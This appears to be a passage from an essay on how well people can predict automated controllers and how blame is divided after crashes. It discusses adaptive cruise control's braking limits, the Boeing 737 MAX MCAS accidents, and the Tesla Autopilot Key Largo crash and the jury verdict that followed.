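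Adaptive cruise control now differs a good deal between cars, so a driver who changes cars can't assume that the new one will do what the old one did. Some systems work only above a minimum speed, while others can follow a car down to a standstill and hold the brakes. Many newer cars combine radar with a camera, which can recognise the back of a car whether or not it is moving, and some will brake for a stationary vehicle in at least some conditions. Many also have automatic emergency braking, a separate function that may brake harder at the last moment.

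Adaptive cruise control that ignores stationary objects can make a car speed up towards one. Suppose a driver has set 30 m/s and is following a van at 25 m/s. The van changes lanes to avoid a broken-down car. The system now has nothing to follow, so it accelerates towards 30 m/s. An engineer could have predicted this exactly. The driver may have watched her car stop smoothly behind other vehicles in a hundred traffic jams, and that experience would not lead her to expect it.

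### Too little braking

Detecting the stopped car may not be enough, because the standard also limits how hard ACC may brake. The first edition capped the average over two seconds at 3.0 m/s², and ISO (2010) raised the cap to 3.5. The 2018 edition allows up to 5 m/s² at low speed, as Tordeux and colleagues report, but the limit falls to 3.5 as speed rises. At 30 m/s and 3.5 m/s²,

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 900 ÷ 7 ≈ 129 m

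If the system detects a stopped car 100 m away and brakes at once, it still hits it:

impact speed = √(900 − 2 × 3.5 × 100) = √200 ≈ 14 m/s

That is about 50 km/h. A car built to the 2018 limit could brake a little harder as it slowed and would hit at a slightly lower speed. Tordeux and colleagues also cite an estimate that ACC takes between half a second and a second to respond. With a one-second delay, the car travels 30 m before it begins to brake and hits at about 20 m/s. The gap formula would require more than 13 m/s² of braking here, more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so the outcome depends on the cap on braking.

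The driver can brake much harder than the system. At 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for an emergency stop on a dry road, she needs 56 m to stop, which leaves her about a second and a half to react. If she waits two seconds to see whether her car will brake, and it doesn't, she hits the stopped car at about 16 m/s. So her belief about the system can cause the crash even if she is watching the road.

### What owners believe

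The most detailed early survey is *Use of Advanced In-Vehicle Technology By Young and Older Early Adopters*, by Jenness, Lerner and colleagues (2008). They sent questionnaires to 10,000 customers of a Californian motoring club's insurance arm and received 1,659 back, 370 of them from people who had ACC. Of these owners, 72% said they knew of no warnings or limitations from the manufacturer. Manuals usually warned about stopped cars in the driver's lane, but when asked how well ACC would help them avoid hitting one, 43% of the owners answered "fairly well" or "perfectly".

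More driving did not correct the belief. It was commonest among the owners who had driven their cars furthest:

| Miles driven in the car | Fairly well or perfectly | Poorly | Not at all | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 39% | 7% | 19% | 35% |
| 10,000 to 29,999 | 41% | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| 30,000 or more | 56% | 11% | 8% | 24% |

Jenness and colleagues found this surprising. A likely explanation is that the car slows for moving traffic every day, while a stationary car in a fast lane is rare, so drivers mostly see the system work. But each owner answered the survey only once, and people who trust ACC may drive more.

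Some of the owners' other answers were more reassuring. Although 24% thought ACC would help them avoid a collision in stop-and-go traffic, 85% avoided using it there. Only two of the 327 owners said they had hit something while using ACC. Another twelve said they had crashed or nearly crashed in a different car with ordinary cruise control because they expected it to slow down by itself.

Owners also knew about some failures from experience. About 29% agreed that their system sometimes locked on to a vehicle other than the one immediately ahead. The figure was 54% among Infiniti owners and 4% among BMW owners. Drivers encounter these mistakes often enough to learn about them, unlike failures involving a stopped car.

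In *Drivers' Understanding of Adaptive Cruise Control Limitations*, Dickie and Boyle (2009) grouped drivers by whether they were aware of ACC's limits, unaware of them or unsure. All three groups trusted ACC highly, but the unaware and unsure drivers were more willing to use it when tired or on winding roads. Dickie and Boyle suggest that longer use might help drivers learn the limits, but this fits poorly with the mileage figures, at least for limits that drivers rarely encounter.

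These surveys concern early systems, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Evaluating Drivers Knowledge of VA* (2024) still describes drivers as often misunderstanding what such features can do.

### How a first description shapes what drivers learn

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *Effects of Preliminary Information about Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested how much the first explanation matters. They chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of an ACC system, including all its potential failures. Another read an idealised description that omitted the failures. The third read about additional failures that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway with the same system, three times within six weeks.

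The groups' mental models converged on the correct one, but their trust developed differently. Failures did not damage trust if drivers knew about them in advance. Beggiato reports in his doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, that trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they met the same failures as everyone else. It also rose, from a lower start, in the group that had read about imaginary failures. In the group with the idealised description, trust fell steadily and did not recover.

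The drivers also had a second, visual task, and Beggiato used the time they spent on it to measure how alert they were to trouble. The correctly informed drivers spent less time on the task before situations in which the system might fail. Drivers who had not read about these situations did so only after experiencing one. A first encounter is harmless in a simulator but may end in a crash on a motorway.

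The drivers gradually forgot warnings about failures that never happened, and by the second drive they had become less careful in those situations. Beggiato found similar forgetting on real roads. Fifteen drivers without ACC experience read the manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km, but they tended to forget limits they had not experienced. This matters for the stopped car because a driver who has not yet encountered one cannot tell a true warning about a rare failure from a false one. Beggiato recommends that cars remind drivers of such limits from time to time.

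The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports on people learning to use ACC in their own cars. According to Ford Authority's *New Car Owners Fail To Fully Grasp Adaptive Cruise Control* (2022), the study followed 39 new owners for six months. They learned more about the system's limits, but still understood its operation less well than drivers who had received a little instruction beforehand.

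However, giving drivers a manual may not be enough to teach them the limits of ACC. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping ADAS Comprehension* (2023) compared road users with a strong and a weak understanding of driver assistance. Both groups tended to know ACC's basic function, but they differed in their understanding of its limitations. The strong group had learned by trial and error, and the weak group from the manual. The weak group was also six years older on average and slightly more likely to own ACC. The comparison suggests that owning a car with ACC and reading the manual are poor evidence that a driver knows the system's limits, though it doesn't show that manuals confuse people.

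### Predictable from the manual

ACC's rules are simple enough to write down, and a driver could predict from the manual that it may ignore a stopped car. Yet many drivers expect it to brake, so ACC is predictable from its rules but not from drivers' intuitions. Popowski and colleagues' work on social media feeds helps to explain this. People predict an algorithm well if it applies an idea much as a person would. A person who keeps a safe distance from the car in front also stops for a stationary car, but ACC may not. Few drivers would guess that it might stop for a car that was moving ten seconds ago but hit one that was already stationary.

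The manual also doesn't tell the driver enough to predict what the system will do in a particular case. It may warn her that the system might not respond to stationary vehicles, so she can foresee that kind of failure, but to predict how it will respond to the car ahead, she would have to know whether the radar has detected that car. The 2010 standard recommended a dashboard signal showing that the system had detected a vehicle, but did not require one. The standard does require the manual to state how hard ACC can brake, but a driver who reads "3.5 m/s²" still has to work out that ACC cannot stop her car within 100 m at her speed.

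### Is the driver to blame?

Suppose a driver who never learned about this limit runs into a stopped car with ACC on. One argument for blaming her is that she could easily have learned about it. The maker put a written warning in her glovebox, and reading a few pages is a small burden compared with the harm a car can do. In this she resembles John, who threw away the instruction booklet. She also didn't need the warning to avoid the crash. ACC is a Level 1 system, so watching the road was still her job, and she would have braked for the stopped car if she had been driving without it. Scully, Hoyos and Cades note in a review of research on ACC that it has been offered to drivers as a convenience rather than a safety system. The New Jersey judges' reasoning about Packin applies well to her, because she had only to look and touch the brake.

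That argument is convincing if she was looking at her phone. Her ignorance of the limit then hardly matters, because she would have been careless even with a system that usually braked for stopped cars. The argument is weaker if she was watching, saw the car, and waited a moment too long because her own car had always slowed down before. Packin had many seconds to notice his rising speed and correct it. She had about a second and a half, and for the first part of that time she could not have told whether her car was about to brake or had not detected anything.

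Her failure to read the manual is also weak grounds for blaming her. NHTSA's *Use of Advanced In-Vehicle Technology by Young and Older Early Adopters* (2008) reports that two-thirds of the ACC owners surveyed said they had used the manual to learn the system, and that 72% knew of no warnings. If both figures are right, well over a third had used the manual and still did not know of any warnings. Some of them may have read the warning and forgotten it, as Beggiato's drivers did. This is an ordinary case of Zimmerman's problem, because such a driver did not choose to forget, and it is hard to identify when she did something wrong. A person who borrows or rents the car may never have seen the manual.

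The maker, however, can hardly call her mistake unforeseeable. NHTSA called the belief that ACC will help avoid a stopped car "alarming" in 2008, so a company selling ACC since then has had good reason to expect that many buyers hold it. The company could also do more about it than any one driver. Seppelt and Lee (2006) argue that drivers need to understand the system's braking and sensor limits so they can step in when a situation exceeds them. A maker could help by showing on the dashboard whether the system has detected the car ahead, or by reminding drivers of limits they have not yet encountered. A sentence in the manual meets the standard, but given these surveys it is weak evidence that the driver knew.

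Makers could fairly reply that drivers ignore reminders too, and that a mistake can be common without being reasonable, as speeding is. But speeding drivers usually know the limit, whereas these drivers have a false belief that the car's ordinary behaviour encourages. A driver who was watching and waited too long therefore deserves less blame than one who was not watching, and the maker deserves some blame in both cases if it relied on the manual alone. The maker's blame does not cancel the driver's, since either could have prevented the crash.

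## The Boeing 737 MAX: a simple rule that pilots could not foresee

Boeing left MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), part of the 737 MAX's flight control software, out of the pilots' manuals. Pilots therefore could not look up what it did, as drivers can look up whether adaptive cruise control brakes for a stopped car. MCAS was a rule-based controller with a rule not much longer than a thermostat's. In October 2018 and March 2019, it acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners, which crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

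### The rule

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, gets too large and the wing loses lift. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these tended to push the nose up further at a high angle of attack. The control column would have become lighter in the pilot's hands as the aircraft approached a stall, which certification rules forbid. Boeing wrote MCAS to prevent this, and to make the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

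MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, which they call trimming, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pushing or pulling on the column. They usually trim with an electric switch on the control wheel, but they can also cut the power to the trim motor and turn a separate wheel by hand.

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS followed this rule:

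1. If the autopilot is off, the flaps are fully up and the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on speed, trim the nose down by up to 2.5°.
2. When the measured angle falls below the threshold, move the stabiliser back.
3. If a pilot uses the trim switch, stop. If the measured angle is still too high five seconds after the pilot lets go, start again.

Boeing originally limited each MCAS command to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, but raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27° a second, so a full command took a little over nine seconds. The stabiliser can move only 4.2° nose-down from its neutral position, so two full commands without correction would use up all of that travel. Boeing told some officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, that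 MCAS would now work at low speeds too. But it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, and the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known of the change.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read much too high, lowering the nose did not bring the reading below the threshold. Cruise control measures the effect of each adjustment and eases off, but MCAS with a faulty sensor could repeat its command for as long as the pilots kept trimming the nose back up.

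### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor of a nearly new Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the results.

Another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall, and kept shaking for the whole 96-minute flight. He knew about the new sensor. After comparing the instruments, he concluded that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned them that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes 40 seconds and twelve MCAS commands, the captain cut the power to the trim motor. When he restored it, the trouble returned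 almost at once, so he cut it again. After landing, he reported the faulty airspeed and altitude readings, but not the shaking column or the trim problem.

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people aboard. The captain's control column shook as the nose lifted, and warnings appeared that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, though they had no way of knowing why. After they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

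The captain countered each command, but his switch moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. Once, MCAS lowered the trim by about 1.5° in six seconds, and he needed eight seconds to restore it. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic controllers were giving them new headings.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much he had been trimming. In the last minute of the flight, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. He pulled the column with up to 103 pounds (47 kg) of force, more than the 75-pound maximum in certification rules, but could not hold the nose up. The aircraft hit the sea eleven minutes after take-off.

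### Ethiopian 302

Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The American accident investigation agency, the NTSB, writes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that the new text described how a false angle-of-attack reading could trim the nose down repeatedly. The text told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which meant cutting the power to the trim motor, and to leave the power off for the rest of the flight.

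Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, 59° higher than the right one. The captain's column shook, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly countered this, but five seconds after he finished, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. He fully countered the second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them.

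The pilots had stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. They could now trim only with the hand wheel, which is harder to turn the faster an aircraft flies. The engines were still at take-off thrust, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs by a pilot, which suggests that the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

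### Why the pilots could not predict it

Any airline pilot could have applied the rule if they had known it. But Boeing proposed to the FAA in March 2016 that MCAS be left out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences between the MAX and the previous 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews should not encounter it in normal flight, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. American rules also keep information out of the manual if it is not directly relevant to airworthiness or concerns something the crew does not control.

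This reasoning has some merit, because a user does not need to know how every controller works. A driver can predict cruise control without knowing its gains, because she knows that her car has it and what it is for, and she sees it work every day. But MAX pilots could not read about MCAS, and it normally stayed inactive, so they could not learn about it from experience either. Their experience on earlier 737s could even mislead them. On those planes, pulling back on the column stopped electric nose-down trim. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to lower the nose even when a pilot was pulling back.

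Both crashes began with a false reading, so a description of how MCAS normally worked would not have been enough for pilots to foresee them. A pilot who knew only the rule would have expected MCAS to activate near a stall, not in an ordinary climb. To foresee these dives, the pilot also had to know that the rule relied on a single sensor and what would happen if that sensor failed. Boeing's records showed 25 cases in 17 years in which a 737's stall warning had gone off during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. At about one case per ten million flight hours, few pilots would ever see one, but Boeing could expect more. In the terms used for the car that brakes at bridges, Boeing could foresee the kind of failure and estimate its frequency, while the pilots could not do either.

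The faulty sensor also made it hard for the pilots to work out what was happening. It fed the stall warning and the calculations of airspeed and altitude as well as MCAS, so one fault produced several alarms, most of which indicated problems other than the trim. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been more useful. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but a software error made it work only in aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020.

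MCAS was therefore nearly impossible for pilots to predict, even though its rule was simple. Whether people can foresee what a controller will do depends partly on its complexity, but also on what its maker tells them and how it behaves when a part fails.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its engineers rated this a "major" hazard in normal flight, a middle category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined much of the design. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so one sensor was enough. The limit for a hazardous failure is once in ten million hours, which generally means comparing two sensors.

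The rating depended on how pilots would react. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the controls and could counter it by flying normally, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and would follow the procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance permitted all these assumptions. Boeing also relied on the guidance that pilots respond within three seconds, one of the figures for which Elish and Hwang could find no supporting study.

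Boeing tested its assumptions about how pilots would respond in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS, so its test pilots felt the nose drop without a shaking column or disagreeing instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. None of the three crews who faced the failure responded as Boeing had assumed. The first captain to face it, on the Lion Air aircraft, got the plane under control but needed more than three minutes to do what Boeing had expected pilots to do almost immediately.

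Boeing may also have tested too small a movement. Indonesian investigators found that it had simulated an unwanted movement of 0.6° but never one of 2.5°. However, the NTSB reports that Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator after the limit rose and saw no reason to change the rating, so it is unclear exactly what they tested. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would fully trim back each time.

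The weakness in the method had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. Boeing announced in 2019 that a revised MCAS, which needed no new sensors, would activate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never trim so far that a pilot could not overcome it with the column.

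### Should the crews have recognised runaway trim?

Early critics partly blamed the pilots. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that crews had not completely followed the company's procedures in some cases. The critics argued that a pilot did not need to know about MCAS. In their view, he could tell that the stabiliser was moving by itself because the trim wheel beside his knee turned and the column grew heavy, and he should then cut the power to the motor, whatever the cause. The New Jersey judges reasoned similarly that Packin did not have to understand his cruise control, only to touch the brake.

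The argument has real support. Pilots of the previous 737 had to know the runaway stabiliser procedure by heart, and the crew on the evening before the Lion Air crash used it successfully. The training record of flight 610's first officer also mentioned trouble with aircraft handling and with finding the right checklist. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, not all of which concerned Boeing. One factor, reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, was the crew's difficulty in managing the alerts and repeated trimming. The investigators attributed this difficulty to both the situation and the pilots' performance.

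But an ordinary runaway stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped after at most about nine or ten seconds, and whenever a pilot used the trim switch. Another system on the 737 also moves the trim wheel automatically in normal flight, and the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the wheel. Boeing had not included the procedure in the training for pilots moving to the MAX. Even the successful crew, with a captain who knew about the new sensor and a third pilot watching, needed twelve activations to recognise the problem. Their success shows that recovery was possible, but not that an ordinary crew of two should have managed it.

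The Ethiopian pilots are easier to criticise, because the FAA's directive had described the failure four months earlier. They seem to have recognised it quickly, since they used the cutout switches after two activations. One flight proves little, but this is consistent with disclosure helping pilots foresee a kind of failure. Their later mistakes were leaving the stabiliser far out of trim, keeping the thrust high and, it appears, turning the electric trim back on.

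Investigators still disagree about how much these mistakes mattered. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigators' final report names only MCAS activation as the probable cause. American officials argued that the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had reduced thrust and trimmed properly, according to AirlineGeeks' *Ethiopia Releases Final Boeing 737 MAX Accident Report, U.S. Authorities Question Report*. In further comments, NTSB (2023) repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The complaint is fair, because investigators who ignore the crew cannot explain why a warned crew still lost control. But it does little to reduce Boeing's responsibility, because Boeing's safety case depended on pilots not making such mistakes under stress.

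The legal arguments against Packin and Baker also apply poorly to these pilots. The Kansas judges stressed that Baker had chosen to let a device do part of the driving. The pilots had not chosen to use MCAS, which worked only when the autopilot was off and they were flying by hand. Like Packin with his brake, they had a control that stopped the system, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released that control unless they also cut the motor's power.

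### The criminal and civil cases

Official blame moved towards Boeing and the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors then charged one former employee, Mark Forkner, who had been the 737's chief technical pilot and had dealt with the FAA over manuals and training. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022, after his lawyers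 argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed.

The defence suggests that it is hard to blame individuals for what a company could have foreseen. The House committee concluded that even the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing had the sensor records, the test results and the design, but perhaps no one person put them together. That may excuse a particular employee, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which could have assigned someone to do it.

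Boeing was charged over what it had told the regulator, not over the deaths, but the victims' families persuaded the court that the two were connected. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, sets out the reasoning in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026): if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. The evidence about the crews makes this plausible for Lion Air but less certain for Ethiopian 302, whose pilots had some warning.

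The case ended without a conviction. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. Under a new deal in 2025, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

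Juries were still deciding civil claims in August 2026, when a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that his widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court. The jury therefore had to decide how much Boeing owed, not how to divide the blame between the company and the pilots.

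## The Key Largo Autopilot crash, and how people divide blame between driver and car

The federal jurors in Miami who decided *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025 had to divide the blame, unlike the jurors in the Boeing case. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot had driven through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a young woman standing beyond it, while the driver, George McGee, felt for his phone on the floor. The jurors held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Two criminal cases and several experiments suggest that people often put most of the blame on the driver, even when the driver had far less chance than McGee to prevent a crash.

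### Autopilot in 2019

Autopilot's two main functions were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's version of adaptive cruise control, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Together they made a supervised driving system (Level 2). The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

In this software, neural networks trained on labelled images found lane lines, vehicles and other objects in the camera pictures, and code that was still mostly hand-written used the results to steer and set the speed. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, described this division in public talks and said the networks were gradually replacing the hand-written code.

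The trial documents fit that description. Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, describes a camera-based system that followed clear lane markings. Other behaviour in the court record seems to come from written rules. Away from highways, the cruise control would not exceed 45 mph (72 km/h). A driver could go faster by pressing the accelerator, as with ordinary cruise control. After six seconds of this, Autosteer kept steering, but a dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake.

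### The crash

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. McGee bought the car in early 2019, partly to help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April he was making that drive after dark, on a two-lane country road with almost no lighting. He was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. His foot was on the accelerator and the car was doing about 62 mph (100 km/h) with Autosteer on.

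He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight across and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 m) away, which is 11 seconds at that speed. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop, so McGee had more than enough room. The dashboard message about braking had appeared 66 seconds before the impact. The only later alert was visual and came 1.65 seconds before the impact, when Autopilot switched itself off. The car was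 then about 46 m from the Tahoe, too close to stop even if McGee had braked hard instantly.

The car had detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Tesla says these detections came from a "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. It says the emergency braking responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, and that every other car in 2019 had the same limit because a car that braked for objects outside its lane would often brake unnecessarily. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

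If Tesla's explanation is right, the image recognition worked, and the car kept going because engineers had not connected its detections to the brakes. Anyone who knew the design could have predicted that the car would drive straight on, so the crash had little to do with the difficulty of predicting a learned controller. It resembles the case of adaptive cruise control and the stopped car, in which the maker knows about a fixed limit and many drivers do not.

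### What McGee could expect from the car

McGee said he understood that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that stopping for them was his job. But he also believed that it would avoid collisions, and that "if there was a parked car, it would stop and not hit it". He said his ideas about Autopilot came from information in the vehicle and probably from online videos, one of which showed Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

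The first part of this evidence is very damaging to McGee. According to Tesla, he had driven through the junction dozens of times and agreed that the car had stopped there only because he pressed the brake. He could therefore foresee that the car would run this stop sign unless he braked. Packin, by contrast, did not know that his cruise control would run away. McGee's mistaken belief about parked cars explains, at most, why he felt safe looking down.

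The plaintiffs argued that this feeling of safety was the problem and that Tesla had encouraged it. Their expert, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had dropped his phone and assumed the car would keep him safe. But McGee had not described his thoughts that way, and Cummings conceded that she had no study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the case go to a jury. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her reasoning that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought drivers might have trouble finding the warnings in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

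Tesla replied that it had warned McGee repeatedly. It had written in the manual that Autosteer was only for highways and other limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, and every time he switched Autosteer on, he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla also argued that no ordinary consumer expects a car to brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

The point about the accelerator is strong, because that rule is simple and most drivers know it from ordinary cruise control. Tesla is less convincing when it treats the wider belief as unreasonable, since its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said much the same thing. In 2016 Musk said the radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense, even "an alien spaceship", and trigger braking. A Tesla commercial from before McGee bought his car said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Shortly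 before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, but said the car would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard any of these remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. The commercial and the remarks therefore show little about what he believed, but they are better evidence of what Tesla should have expected other buyers to believe.

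### What Tesla could expect from drivers

Tesla had reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The same share of all Tesla's customers would be a large number of people.

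Tesla also had records of how McGee himself used Autopilot. If a driver ignored the warnings to pay attention, the car gave him a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but only until he put the car into park and back into drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in three months, and he often pulled over, reset the system and carried on. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla could therefore foresee that McGee would use Autopilot carelessly, though not when or where he would crash. Yet it had not trained him further or significantly restricted his use of the system.

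The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida also quotes NHTSA's later finding that Autopilot's control of the driver's attention was too weak for how much of the driving it took on. Tesla objects that NHTSA reached this view five years after the crash. That is a fair objection to using the finding as evidence of what Tesla knew in 2019, but the NTSB had made its recommendations earlier.

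Tesla's best defence was that its competitors had made similar choices. Of the more than 70 models that offered driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac that allowed hands-free driving, used maps to restrict where the system worked, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. Tesla's tests of the most advanced 2019 cars suggested that none would have avoided this crash at McGee's speed. An industry's common practice is evidence of what was reasonable, but a whole industry can underestimate a risk. Tesla's own manual said that Autosteer was not for a road like this one, yet McGee could still switch it on there.

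It is also hard to show that a better design would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have looked for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. His hand was on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, so nothing triggered a warning from the monitoring system. Tesla treats this as proof that the monitoring did not cause the crash, but it is equally evidence that checking a driver's hands is a weak way to catch one who isn't looking. The plaintiffs' most plausible suggestion was a longer suspension after strikeouts. Cummings thought the remedy in a later recall would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot that day. Without Autosteer, a driver who looks down soon feels the car drift and has a reason to look up, but McGee was so careless that nobody can be sure he would have.

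### The verdict and the appeal

Under Florida law, as Tesla's motion explains, jurors can find a design defective in two ways. They can ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The Miami jurors found a defect that had contributed to the harm, and found that McGee's negligence had contributed too (Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm's account of the case). Tesla pays only its own share of the compensation:

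| | Total loss | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla owes | | $242.6 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla had also had a chance to settle, for $60 million, and refused, according to Fortune (2025).

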